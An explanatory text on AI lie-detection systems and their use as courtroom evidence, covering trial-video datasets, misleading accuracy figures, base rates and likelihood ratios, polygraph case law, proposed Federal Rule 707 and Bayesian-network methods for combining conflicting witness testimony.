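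The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl tested a system derived from Silent Talker on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. The European Commission advertised the project as a "success story" in 2018. After politicians and privacy groups protested, a spokesperson described it as purely theoretical research.

Current systems work much the same way, with more inputs. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, provided as a starting point for teams in a lie-detection competition. One program examines the face in each frame of the video. Others measure the direction of gaze, estimate emotions, and record action units, which are numbered movements of the facial muscles, such as raising the corners of the lips. The sound is converted into a spectrogram, a chart of how the energy in the voice is spread across pitches over time. A neural network combines all this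 into a number between 0 and 1, and the system classifies 0.5 or higher as a lie.

The combining step is easier to follow in an older system. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Deception Detection in Videos*, trained separate classifiers on movement, brief facial expressions, voice and words, then took a weighted average of their scores:

S = α₁·s(movement) + α₂·s(expressions) + α₃·s(voice) + α₄·s(words)

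The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the researchers chose them by testing different values on part of the data. In an invented example, the driver scores 0.7 for movement (weight 0.4), 0.6 for expressions (0.2), 0.4 for voice (0.3) and 0.3 for words (0.1). Then S = 0.28 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.55, and the system classifies her as lying, mainly because of how she moved.

### 121 clips

Much of the evidence about AI lie detection in court comes from one dataset, Real-life Trial, which also supplied the American trial statements in the text tests. For *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015), Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues collected 121 clips of defendants and witnesses, many from famous American trials. The clips average 28 seconds and show 56 speakers. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) still described it as the only known public video dataset of high-stakes lies.

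The labels come mostly from how the cases ended. After a guilty verdict, a clip of the defendant denying the crime counts as a lie, and so does testimony in the defendant's favor. Clips of other witnesses in the same trial generally count as true, as do statements by people the courts later exonerated. For some clips, the police had checked what the speaker said.

A system trained on these clips, like any system trained on verdicts, also learns the courts' mistakes. If Mervilus had denied the robbery on camera, the clip would have been labeled a lie after his first trial and the truth after his second. The labeling also puts many defendants in one group and many witnesses in the other, so a system could score well by telling defendants from witnesses. It might also learn to recognize a type of video, because the exonerees' clips came from the Innocence Project's website and their lighting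 and camera angles may differ from those of courtroom footage.

For the first experiment on the dataset, two people noted each speaker's gestures and expressions by hand. A simple algorithm that used these notes and the transcripts classified 75.2% of the clips correctly. Three people who watched the same clips with sound classified between 54% and 60% correctly. This comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, because Pérez-Rosas and colleagues tried two algorithms with several combinations of features. Given the same information, the other algorithm scored 50.4%, the same as a program that called every clip a lie.

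Courtroom footage is also hard for software to analyze. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) had to discard 40 of the 121 clips because its program could not track the face or because the camera was pointing at something else while the witness spoke.

### Recognizing people instead of lies

Many speakers appear in more than one clip, and Wu and colleagues noticed that the same person is often lying in all of them or truthful in all of them. If some of a speaker's clips are in the training data and others are in the test data, a system can recognize the person and repeat the label. This could have happened in the earlier study by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, who tested on one clip at a time and used all the others for training. Wu and colleagues prevented it by putting all of a speaker's clips in either the training data or the test data. Their system still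 scored 0.877 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

That is a strong result, but separating the speakers does not remove every shortcut. In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya (2022) deliberately built a lie detector that guessed each speaker's sex from the video, then labelled the women liars and the men truthful. It was right on 64.6% of the trial clips, compared with 57.4% for a classifier trained normally on the same kind of movement data that Wu and colleagues had used. (On a second measure, the normal classifier scored higher, 69.3 to 59.3.) A system that has learned this pattern can apply it to new speakers, so testing it on new speakers from the same dataset would not expose the problem. Some papers had reported up to 99% accuracy on these clips. When Mambreyan and Punskaya applied leading techniques to a dataset without the bias, the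 results were no better than chance.

An experiment in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the 2025 study that also tested GPT-4o on the trial transcripts, supports the same conclusion. A neural network trained on silent video classified 82% of the trial clips correctly but only 54% of clips from MU3D, a laboratory dataset. Miah and colleagues suggest that the laboratory speakers hid their feelings better because they were following a script. Another explanation is that recognizing the person, or the person's sex, doesn't help in MU3D, because each of its 80 speakers tells two truths and two lies.

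### Scores on unfamiliar videos

In March, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported one of the highest recent scores on the trial clips, 87.8%, in *DecepGPT*. They do not say whether any speaker appeared in both the training and test clips. They also ran three cross-dataset tests using game-show and laboratory videos but no trial clips, and DecepGPT averaged 60.1%. In June, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, ran the same tests on a rival system and got 57.0%.

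The most informative courtroom score is 71.2%, reported in *ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They trained their system on other videos and used the trial clips only for testing, so it could not have memorized the speakers. With so few clips, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and the clips are still labeled truthful or deceptive mostly by case outcome. Even so, the score is well above what people usually achieve.

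Any such figure needs to be compared with the score of a program that always gives the same answer, because some of these datasets contain far more lies than truths, or the reverse.

| Test videos, from a source not used in training | System | Accuracy | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | ThinkDeception | 71.2% | 50.4% |
| Box of Lies (game show) | ThinkDeception | 69.4% | 82.2% |
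| DOLOS (game show) | DecepGPT | 63.5% | 53.7% |
| Bag-of-Lies (laboratory) | DecepGPT | 59.6% | 50.2% |
| MU3D (laboratory) | DecepGPT | 57.2% | 50.0% |

ThinkDeception's 69.4% on Box of Lies looks respectable until one notices that 862 of the 1,049 clips are lies.

The SVC competition, in which organizers rerun the teams' programs themselves, shows how badly accuracy can mislead. The winner in 2026 scored 71.4%, and the runner-up 57.6%. But the runner-up's F1 score was only 7.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's accusations that are correct, with recall, the share of lies it catches:

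F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If either precision or recall is close to zero, so is F1. The runner-up's two scores imply that it correctly identified lies in fewer than 2% of the clips, and that nearly all its right answers came from judging truthful clips truthful. They also imply that at least 56% of the clips were truthful, so a program that judged every clip truthful would have been right about as often, or more often.

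The winner's F1 was 63.9, so it caught many lies. Its program turned facial measurements into written descriptions, which an LLM then analyzed. A year earlier, the winner had an accuracy of 62.4% and an F1 of 43.9 (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *SVC 2025*). This may be real progress, but the clips in the two finals may not have been equally difficult.

### Language models that watch video

General-purpose models that accept video have done worse than systems trained for the task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, two models from 2024, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, judged the silent trial clips with 51–52% accuracy. When they also had the transcript, they reached about 64%. GPT-4o did far better without video, using the transcript and some labeled examples. The video models may do poorly partly because they process only a few frames. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one woman as making minimal hand gestures,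 although human annotators had recorded complex ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 39.5% on the trial clips in Song and colleagues' test, which is worse than guessing, possibly because it treated signs of agitation as signs of lying. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues had found that the people labeled truthful in these clips blinked and shook their heads more often than the people labeled liars. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 62% on DOLOS, 53% on Bag-of-Lies and 52% on MU3D when Zhang and colleagues tested it without special training. Such scores depend a good deal on the setup. For example, GPT-4o scored 59.5% on DOLOS in Zhang and colleagues' test and 66.4% in Huang and colleagues'.

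A witness has no way to contest a bare score. ThinkDeception and DecepGPT both write out reasons for their verdicts, but this may not solve the problem. A ThinkDeception report may mention raised brows as a sign of stress, or a smile that does not reach the eyes, and conclude that the speaker's manner contradicts their words. But training rewarded the model for describing such a conflict if the clip was labeled "deceptive" and penalized it if the label was "truthful". The reported conflict may therefore be little more than a restatement of the verdict. Training also rewarded descriptions that matched the measured face and voice, so the brows may really have moved, but the report does not establish that lying caused the movement.

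### Products for lawyers

Companies already sell this kind of analysis to lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025) describes TruthOrLie.ai, which analyzes speech, facial expressions and body language in recorded or live depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. The app displays up to four red bars and the word "lie". The company's founder, Michael Breyer, says its accuracy in internal tests is "constantly over 70%". He suggests using a high reading as a reason to ask more questions, which is much safer than treating it as proof.

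The company trained the system on videos of known lies, and its demonstration features famous people whose lies came out later. No one can tell from such a demonstration how often the system flags honest people as lying. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that he had used it to prepare witnesses, and said he would tell the other side and offer them the tool too. If witnesses can practice in front of the software until the bars disappear, a good reading at the deposition will be weaker evidence of honesty.

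Sellers of older products made larger claims. Converus, whose EyeDetect measures how much a person's pupils widen, cited studies showing about 85% accuracy. Discern Science claimed similar accuracy for a kiosk that analyzes face and voice. As of 2020, no independent group had replicated Discern's results, and a psychologist on Converus's own advisory board said he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field.

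Wexler.ai, a London company, sells lawyers a tool that checks a witness's statements against the case documents and ignores the witness's face. The lawyer uploads the documents, and the software flags conflicting statements during the deposition. It would flag the driver's claim that she was in no hurry and bring up the contradicting message to her manager, which everyone in the room could check.

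### Witnesses unlike those in the training data

A system trained on few people like a witness may misjudge her. The training group in a 2018 paper on Silent Talker had 32 people, with twice as many men as women and no Black or Hispanic participants. One of Silent Talker's developers told MIT Technology Review that he was not sure whether the system needed separate settings for ethnicity or age.

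Huang and colleagues tested lie detection across countries with 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a game show in which two impostors and one honest contestant all claim the same identity. DecepGPT averaged 62.6% accuracy when they trained and tested it on the same country, and 57.7% when they tested it on a different one. Both figures are below the 66.7% it would have scored by calling everyone a liar, since two-thirds of the clips are lies. The Vietnamese and Bulgarian sets are also very small, with 66 and 51 clips. The experiment suggests that such systems transfer poorly between countries, but it cannot show how much of the loss comes from culture and how much from different studios, languages and cameras.

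None of these video studies report separate error rates for witnesses who are disabled, traumatized or speaking a second language, but there are good reasons to expect more errors for them. Huang and colleagues examined cues including averted gaze, slow or fast speech, long pauses and filler words. Many autistic people avoid eye contact, and Parkinson's disease can leave a face almost still. An assault survivor may sound flat or break down when a lawyer asks about the assault. Someone testifying in a second language may pause to find a word.

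Of the cues discussed here, only hesitation has some direct evidence. Miah and colleagues found that language models often cited an "um" or "uh" in the transcript as a reason for calling a statement a lie, sometimes when the statement was true. When Llama 3.1, one of these models, cited filler words, it was right in 84% of 25 trial clips but only 61% of 28 laboratory clips. Nobody has run the same check on people testifying in a language they learned as adults.

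## What a lie-detection result proves about one witness

Suppose a lie detector flags the driver's statement that her light was green. The detector's accuracy figures describe how often it is right across many statements, but the court wants to know how likely this witness is to be lying, given the flag. That depends partly on what share of witnesses lie, which testing the detector cannot establish.

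### A hundred witnesses

Loconte and colleagues calculated an average accuracy of about 74% for text classifiers. If a detector is right 74% of the time on both lies and truths, and 10 of 100 witnesses are lying, it flags 7.4 of the 10 liars and 23.4 (26%) of the 90 honest witnesses. Only 7.4 of the 30.8 flagged witnesses are lying, so a flag is right about 24% of the time.

If 50 of the 100 witnesses are lying, the same detector flags 37 liars and 13 honest witnesses, so 74% of the witnesses it flags are lying.

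In the first group, the detector misjudges 26 witnesses, while a program that called everyone honest would misjudge only 10. Real classifiers can also do worse than such a program. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when nine in ten statements in a dataset are of one kind, classifiers average 83.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common kind would be 90% accurate.

### The likelihood ratio

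Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the same answers with less counting. It is simplest with odds. In the first group there are 10 liars to 90 honest witnesses, so the odds that a witness is lying are 1 to 9. The detector flags 74% of the liars and 26% of the honest witnesses, so among flagged witnesses the ratio of liars to honest people is (10 × 0.74) to (90 × 0.26). That is the original ratio multiplied by 0.74/0.26, which is the likelihood ratio of a flag:

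likelihood ratio = share of lies flagged ÷ share of truths flagged

odds of lying after a flag = odds of lying before it × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is about 2.85, so the new odds are 1/9 × 2.85, or about 0.316. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.316/1.316, or 24%, as before. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, because the detector would flag liars and honest people at the same rate.

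An accuracy figure alone does not give the likelihood ratio. A detector might catch 58% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of truths. It would be 74% accurate on an even mix of lies and truths, like the detector in the example, but its flags would be twice as strong as evidence of lying.

| Source of the flag | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flag is right if 10% lie | Flag is right if 50% lie |
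|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, cheating interviews | 85.8% | 80.5% | 1.07 | 11% | 52% |
| Unaided people, average | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | 12% | 55% |
| Detector in the example | 74% | 26% | 2.8 | 24% | 74% |
| Cautious detector (invented) | 58% | 10% | 5.8 | 39% | 85% |

The first row comes from the Gemini result that Higley reported. The model classified only 19.5% of truths as true and flagged the other 80.5% as lies, and a flag from it is almost no evidence of lying. If the judge thought before the test that there was a 50% chance the driver was lying, a flag would raise that to 52%.

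Raising the probability that a witness is lying from 10% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, which a detector could provide by being right 90% of the time on both lies and truths. Raising it from 10% to 95% takes a ratio of 171, which a detector could provide by being right about 99.4% of the time on both.

### Nobody knows how many witnesses lie

Researchers choose the share of lies in their own experiments. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls an even split between truths and lies "ubiquitous" in the field. Courts don't know what share of witnesses lie, and neither of the perjury estimates mentioned earlier, 8.8% and 29.9%, measures it. If 8.8% of witnesses lied, a flag from the 74% detector would be right about 22% of the time. If 29.9% lied, it would be right about 55% of the time, and a flagged witness would be more likely lying than not.

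Even with an exact rate of lying among all witnesses, a judge could not simply apply it to the driver, who has money at stake, unlike the woman at the bus stop. The judge would have to estimate the starting odds from the rest of the case, and two judges who disagreed about the case would draw different conclusions from the same flag. In a criminal trial, using a general rate is also open to objection on principle, because a prosecutor who told jurors that most defendants who deny a charge are lying would be asking them to hold other people's guilt against this defendant.

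Displaying a probability can hide the problem, because a classifier usually takes its base rate from its training data. The invented classifier described earlier gave the driver's statement a 0.55 probability of being deceptive. If half of its training statements were lies but only one witness in ten lies in court, the corrected probability for the same statement is about 0.12. The correction leaves the weights unchanged and only lowers the constant b by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9.

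### Honest mistakes and cues counted twice

A lie detector makes no error when it clears a witness who is sincere but mistaken. Suppose a perfect detector showed that the woman at the bus stop believes what she said, and that the rates assumed for her earlier hold when she is sincere. Her report would still have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so a judge who began with even odds would end up 60% sure that the light was red, and the detector could not raise that figure.

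Even a correct flag might not show what color the light was. If the woman never saw the light and is lying to help the pedestrian, the light may still have been red. Her testimony would then be worthless, but it would not be evidence for the driver.

A fact-finder who has heard the testimony may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the judge thought there was a 10% chance that the driver was lying, then raised it to 20% after noticing that the driver hesitated over the light. The 74% detector flags the driver too. Multiplying the new odds, 1 to 4, by 2.85 gives a probability of about 42%. But if the detector flagged her only because of the same hesitation, its flag adds no new evidence, and the judge should have stayed at 20%.

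For the second step, the judge needs a different likelihood ratio, one that compares liars and honest people who all hesitated in the same way. Published accuracy figures do not provide it. The judge will also find it hard to assess how much their cues overlap with the machine's if nobody can tell which features produced the score.

### Polygraphs in American courts

American courts faced these questions with the polygraph and its predecessors. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a blood-pressure lie test that a murder defendant had offered in his defense. It held that scientific evidence must be generally accepted by experts in its field before a court can admit it. State and federal courts excluded polygraph results under this rule for decades.

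In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether expert evidence was relevant and reliable, and they could consider whether anyone had tested the method and how often it was wrong. Some federal appeals courts then dropped their automatic bans on polygraph results and let trial judges decide whether to admit them.

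The leading decision on whether a court may still ban polygraph results outright is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman working as an informant on drug investigations, gave a urine sample and then took a polygraph test at his supervisors' request, before anyone knew the urine result. The examiner saw no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken any, and he wanted to support this with the polygraph result. Military Rule of Evidence 707 prohibited any mention of it, and he was convicted.

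The Supreme Court upheld the ban, mainly because scientists disagreed about whether the polygraph worked. Some laboratory studies put its accuracy at around 87%, while critics argued that in the field it was little better than tossing a coin. If those figures apply equally to lies and truths, the dispute was over whether the likelihood ratio was nearly 7 or about 1. The Court also held that the ban had not seriously damaged Scheffer's defense, since he could still testify and present facts.

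Justice Clarence Thomas gave two more reasons, in parts of the opinion that only three other justices joined. The first was that "the jury is the lie detector" in a criminal trial. A fingerprint or DNA expert tells jurors something they could not work out for themselves, whereas a polygraph examiner only adds another opinion about whether the witness is truthful. Jurors might give that opinion too much weight because it looks scientific. The second was that each test would start a side dispute over the questions, the examiner's skill and possible tricks by the person tested.

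The research on human lie detection weakens the first of these. If jurors judge honesty barely better than chance, their role is a poor reason to keep out something more accurate. The concern about excessive weight still holds, because a juror who hears "74% accurate" may well think a flagged witness is 74% likely to be lying, which is true only if half of all witnesses lie.

*Scheffer* allows a ban on polygraph evidence but does not require one, and the Court said that jurisdictions could reasonably differ. In 1998, most states had automatic bans, and only New Mexico generally admitted polygraph results without the agreement of both sides. Federal appeals courts were divided. Two left the decision to trial judges, and another had recently reaffirmed its ban. The ruling concerned polygraphs, so it does not settle what courts should do with an AI system that scores a transcript or a video,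 but judges could apply much of the same reasoning.

### Proposed Federal Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have been working on a rule for AI evidence, also numbered 707 by coincidence, to address a gap in the existing rules. An expert witness who relies on an AI system must satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods. It is less clear what applies when someone without expertise simply reports the output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer might likewise testify that an app displayed the word "lie" during an interview, although a judge could still exclude that as misleading.

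The original proposal, open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. In its report of May 17, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, described the comments as mixed. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no need for a rule yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A witness quoted in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched for such cases involving generative AI and found none. The two claims could both be true, because the committee's example of the problem was facial recognition, which is not generative AI.

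The committee chose not to move the rule forward but rewrote it to cover "artificial intelligence." The new draft requires the party offering the output to show that the output would help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Showing this would ordinarily take an expert, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side must also receive reasonable notice.

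A lie detector would have trouble meeting the requirements in this draft. Judges should consider, according to the accompanying note, whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies or similar evidence show a low error rate. A classifier trained on hotel reviews and wrong about 26% of the time would probably fail on several of these points.

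The draft has no legal force, and in May Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to ask technology experts in the fall whether a rule was needed at all. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and defense lawyers, gives the date as October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

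Bellin would fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI, according to the article abstract quoted in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to bring the absent speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin thinks the exceptions to the rule would still be a good way to decide which AI evidence courts should admit.

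Other jurisdictions are writing their own rules. An Ontario committee has been drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

### Weak evidence that courts already admit

There is still a reasonable case for admitting lie-detection results. Under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it tends to make a fact that matters more or less probable, and any result with a likelihood ratio other than 1 does that. Jurors may already rely on a witness's manner, even though people's unaided accusations of lying have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. It seems odd to exclude a lie-detection result with a measured ratio of 2.8 while telling jurors to consider the witness's manner.

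The argument is strongest when a defendant offers the result, as Scheffer did, because the defense needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. If jurors are 95% sure that a defendant's denial is a lie, and the 74% detector then clears him, their confidence should fall to 87% by Bayes' rule, which is low enough for some jurors to acquit.

But a defendant who can choose the test can also choose which results to show. Suppose he tries three such detectors, each with errors unrelated to the others', and reports only that one of them cleared him. At least one detector would clear an honest defendant 98% of the time and a lying one 59% of the time. Jurors who understood this would lower their estimate of the chance that he was lying only to 92%. Others would give the result too much weight. This objection does not apply to Scheffer, whose supervisors had asked for the test.

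Judges can also exclude relevant evidence that would confuse the jury or waste time, and expert evidence must be reliable as well as relevant. A weak eyewitness at least adds new information about the event, and jurors can understand why a woman who turned round at a bang may have missed the light. A lie detector reanalyzes testimony the jurors have already heard, and the lawyers would have to argue about its training data, its threshold and whether an LLM had reworded the statement.

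The bigger problem is that nobody has measured the 2.8 figure on witnesses in court. It comes from an average over reviews, invented holidays and similar material, and one of Loconte's models fell to chance level on a new dataset. A court could address selective reporting by appointing an independent examiner to run a single test, and it could give the fact-finder a likelihood ratio instead of a verdict. But to calculate that ratio, the examiner would need statements by comparable witnesses, with independent proof of which were lies.

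## Combining conflicting and missing evidence by formal methods

A judge who has decided how far to believe each witness still has to combine their accounts. In the traffic case, witnesses who may all be honest disagree about the light, and a recording that could settle the question may be missing. Some scholars think a court should combine the evidence by calculating a probability. Others think it should compare each side's whole explanation with the other's, or test the stories people naturally build from evidence.

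### Two witnesses and a missing recording

Suppose the judge has heard the driver, the pedestrian and the woman at the bus stop, and thinks red and green are equally likely. A cyclist then testifies that the light was red. The judge estimates that the cyclist would say "red" 80% of the time if it was red and 20% of the time if it was green, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. A shopkeeper testifies that the light was green. The judge thinks he would say so 30% of the time if it was red and 70% of the time if it was green, so his testimony has a ratio of 3/7. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

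odds of red = 1 × 4 × 3/7 = 12/7

That is 12 chances in 19, or about 63%. The witnesses contradict each other, though not necessarily because anyone lied. Red is still more likely because the judge trusts the cyclist's eyesight a little more.

A delivery rider also testifies that the light was red. If she saw it herself and is as reliable as the cyclist, the odds rise to 48/7, or 87%. But if she admits in cross-examination that she was looking at her phone and is repeating what the cyclist told her, the probability should stay at 63%. She would say "red" whenever he did, whatever the color of the light, so her testimony adds nothing to his. Most real pairs of witnesses fall between these two cases, because they have each seen something but have also talked to each other.

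Finally, the driver had a dashcam but does not produce the recording. Lawyers call a conclusion drawn against a party for withholding evidence in this way an adverse inference. The law professor Dale Nance opens a chapter on the subject, *Keynesian Weight in Adjudication* (2016), with an early statement of the rule that failing to produce available evidence raises a presumption about what it would have shown. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the driver would fail to produce the recording if the light was red, and a 20% chance if it was green, since cameras break and memory cards fill up. The ratio is 3, so the odds that the light was red rise to 36/7, a probability of about 84%.

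The inference depends on the difference between those two percentages. If the police took the camera and lost it, the recording would be missing regardless of what it showed, so the ratio would be 1. If the driver wiped the card the day after the pedestrian's lawyer wrote to her, the ratio would be well above 3. In criminal cases the accused has a right to remain silent, and many legal systems limit what a court may infer from that silence.

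### Where the numbers would come from

The judge made up all of these figures. An experimenter could measure how well people report the color of a traffic light at dusk, but the result would be an average, and the cyclist may be better or worse than average. The 20% for the dashcam could come partly from data on how often such cameras fail. The 60% is harder to estimate because it depends on how many drivers hide a damaging recording, and there is no data on those who succeed.

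Published models of whole cases have the same problem. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) models a murder case in which the defendant has a 90% chance of having the victim's blood on his clothes if he was the killer, and an 80% chance if he was only a witness. The researchers chose these figures using their own judgment, and the resulting likelihood ratio of 1.125 makes the blood almost worthless as evidence.

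Forensic scientists are better placed, since they can often measure how common a DNA profile is. Where they lack good data, they can use words instead. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, describes the scale used by the Netherlands Forensic Institute, on which "slightly more likely" means a ratio between 2 and 10, and "much more likely" means one between 100 and 10,000. A judge could use the same scale for the cyclist's testimony. If the judge rated it "slightly more likely", the final figure in the traffic case would lie between 72% (a ratio of 2) and 93% (a ratio of 10), compared with 84% for a ratio of 4. The pedestrian would win his civil claim anywhere in that range, but a prosecutor would fail if proof beyond reasonable doubt means 95%, as some scholars suggest.

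### Bayesian networks

Multiplying ratios works for a few independent items of evidence, but a real case has dozens, many of them connected. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013), Schum credits the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore (1863–1943) with the first attempts to chart such connections. A Bayesian network is a modern chart of this kind with probabilities attached.

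Each node in the network is something that may be true or false, such as "the light was red" or "the cyclist says it was red". An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects how likely the second is, and a table gives the probabilities. In the traffic case, arrows would run from the light to the cyclist's statement and to the shopkeeper's. The delivery rider's statement would have an arrow only from the cyclist's statement, so the software would leave the probability at 63%. The software cannot find out that the rider and the cyclist talked, so somebody has to ask. Mackor thinks drawing the network helps because it forces people to ask.

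*A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) shows how to build these networks for legal cases from a small set of reusable parts. One part separates what a witness says from whether the witness is credible. In a 2018 version, a credible witness's statement has a likelihood ratio of 99, and a statement from a witness who is not credible has a ratio of 1. If the chance that a witness is credible is 90%, the overall ratio is about 16. At 30%, it is only about 1.8. The cyclist's ratio of 4 corresponds to a chance of about 61% that the witness is credible.

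That version comes from *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018), which applied the method to a real killing. In 2011, a woman died in a violent attack while out with her husband in a quiet recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. He said a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. A court convicted the husband of manslaughter. It then emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area and had a map marked with crosses near the scenes. The husband appealed, and the appeal court convicted him again.

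Four researchers built the network in about 24 hours of combined work. They then entered the evidence in stages.

| Evidence added | Probability that the husband was guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Motive and physical capability | 21% |
| Associates said he owned that type of gun; a witness saw a car at a pump station | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple making love in their car, but the husband said they were walking | 96% |
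| Police handled the scene badly and found nobody in the bushes | 80% |
| Evidence about the other killer, and the husband's account of the attack | 46% |
| The other killer did not fit the husband's description | 74% |

The search of the bushes is another case of missing evidence. If the police had sealed off the area at once, finding nobody would have counted heavily against the husband's story. Because they did not, the researchers assumed a 50% chance that the police would have missed a real killer. That chance would have to drop below 8% for the probability of guilt to reach 95%.

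The network contains 99 such numbers, and the obvious objection is that the researchers invented most of them. They replied with a sensitivity analysis, changing each number in turn to see how the result changed. Only seven could individually raise the probability of guilt above 95%. They also argued that fact-finders have to make these judgments anyway, and that stating them as numbers at least lets others challenge them.

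The second reply is better than the first. Changing one number at a time shows little about what happens when several are wrong together. A single assumption about the scene could also change the verdict. When the researchers fixed the number of people in the woods at ten, the probability of guilt rose to just over 95%. They thought a method they developed later would probably have given fewer people than they had originally assumed.

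They also acknowledged that their term "credible" did not distinguish honesty from accuracy. They had assigned a 90% chance that the witness who reported seeing the couple in the car was credible. During the appeal, a visit to the scene showed that from where he said he stood, it would have been hard to see people in a car, let alone what they were doing.

### The amount of evidence

A judge might put the chance that the light was red at 50% after hearing ten good witnesses on each side, or after hearing no evidence, but would know much about the collision only in the first case. Nance calls the amount of evidence behind a probability its Keynesian weight, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote about probability.

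The distinction matters most when someone could still get more evidence. The 63% in the traffic case is based on two bystanders' accounts, and the dashcam recording would probably move it close to 0% or 100%. According to Choice's review of *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), Nance thinks the fact-finder should judge which side the evidence favors, while the court should manage how much evidence there is. A judge who followed this view would first order the driver to hand over the recording, and would let the jury draw an adverse inference from her withholding it only if the order failed.

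When the recording is gone and nobody is to blame, the burden of proof decides which side the uncertainty counts against, but it adds no evidence about the light. At 50%, the pedestrian loses. At 63%, he wins on the usual civil standard, although some scholars would ask whether two bystanders are enough evidence to decide on.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a case of purely statistical evidence to argue that ordinary probability is the wrong measure of proof. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and there are no tickets. The organizer sues one spectator. The chance that this person did not pay is 50.1%, so on a simple reading of "more likely than not" the organizer wins. He could then sue all the others and win every time, including against the 499 who paid.

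Keynesian weight offers a partial answer. The organizer has brought almost no evidence about this spectator, and a court could insist on some, such as testimony from whoever was at the gate. But that does not explain what to do if no better evidence exists. Courts also convict people on largely statistical evidence when the numbers are extreme enough, as they can be with DNA.

### Comparing explanations

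The law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that fact-finders mostly do not calculate probabilities, and should not. Under their theory, relative plausibility, the fact-finder compares the two sides' explanations. In a civil case, the more plausible explanation wins. In a criminal case, the prosecution wins only if there is a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation consistent with innocence.

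In the traffic case, the pedestrian's explanation is that the driver was late and ran a red light. This accounts for the cyclist's testimony, the driver's message to her manager and the missing recording, but it requires the shopkeeper to be mistaken. The driver's explanation accounts for the shopkeeper's testimony but leaves the cyclist's testimony and the missing recording unexplained. A repair receipt showing that her dashcam broke the month before would help her a good deal, even if nobody converted it into a ratio.

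Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, discuss the conjunction problem, a difficulty for probability that Cohen had also raised. A claimant has to prove each element of a claim separately. Suppose the pedestrian must show that the light was red and that the collision caused his back injury, and the jury gives each a probability of 70%, independent of the other. Both exceed 50%, so he has proved each element and wins. Yet the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so his claim as a whole is more likely false than true. Requiring more than 50% for the whole claim would avoid this, but it would make claims with many elements much harder to prove. With five independent elements, each would need a probability of about 87%.

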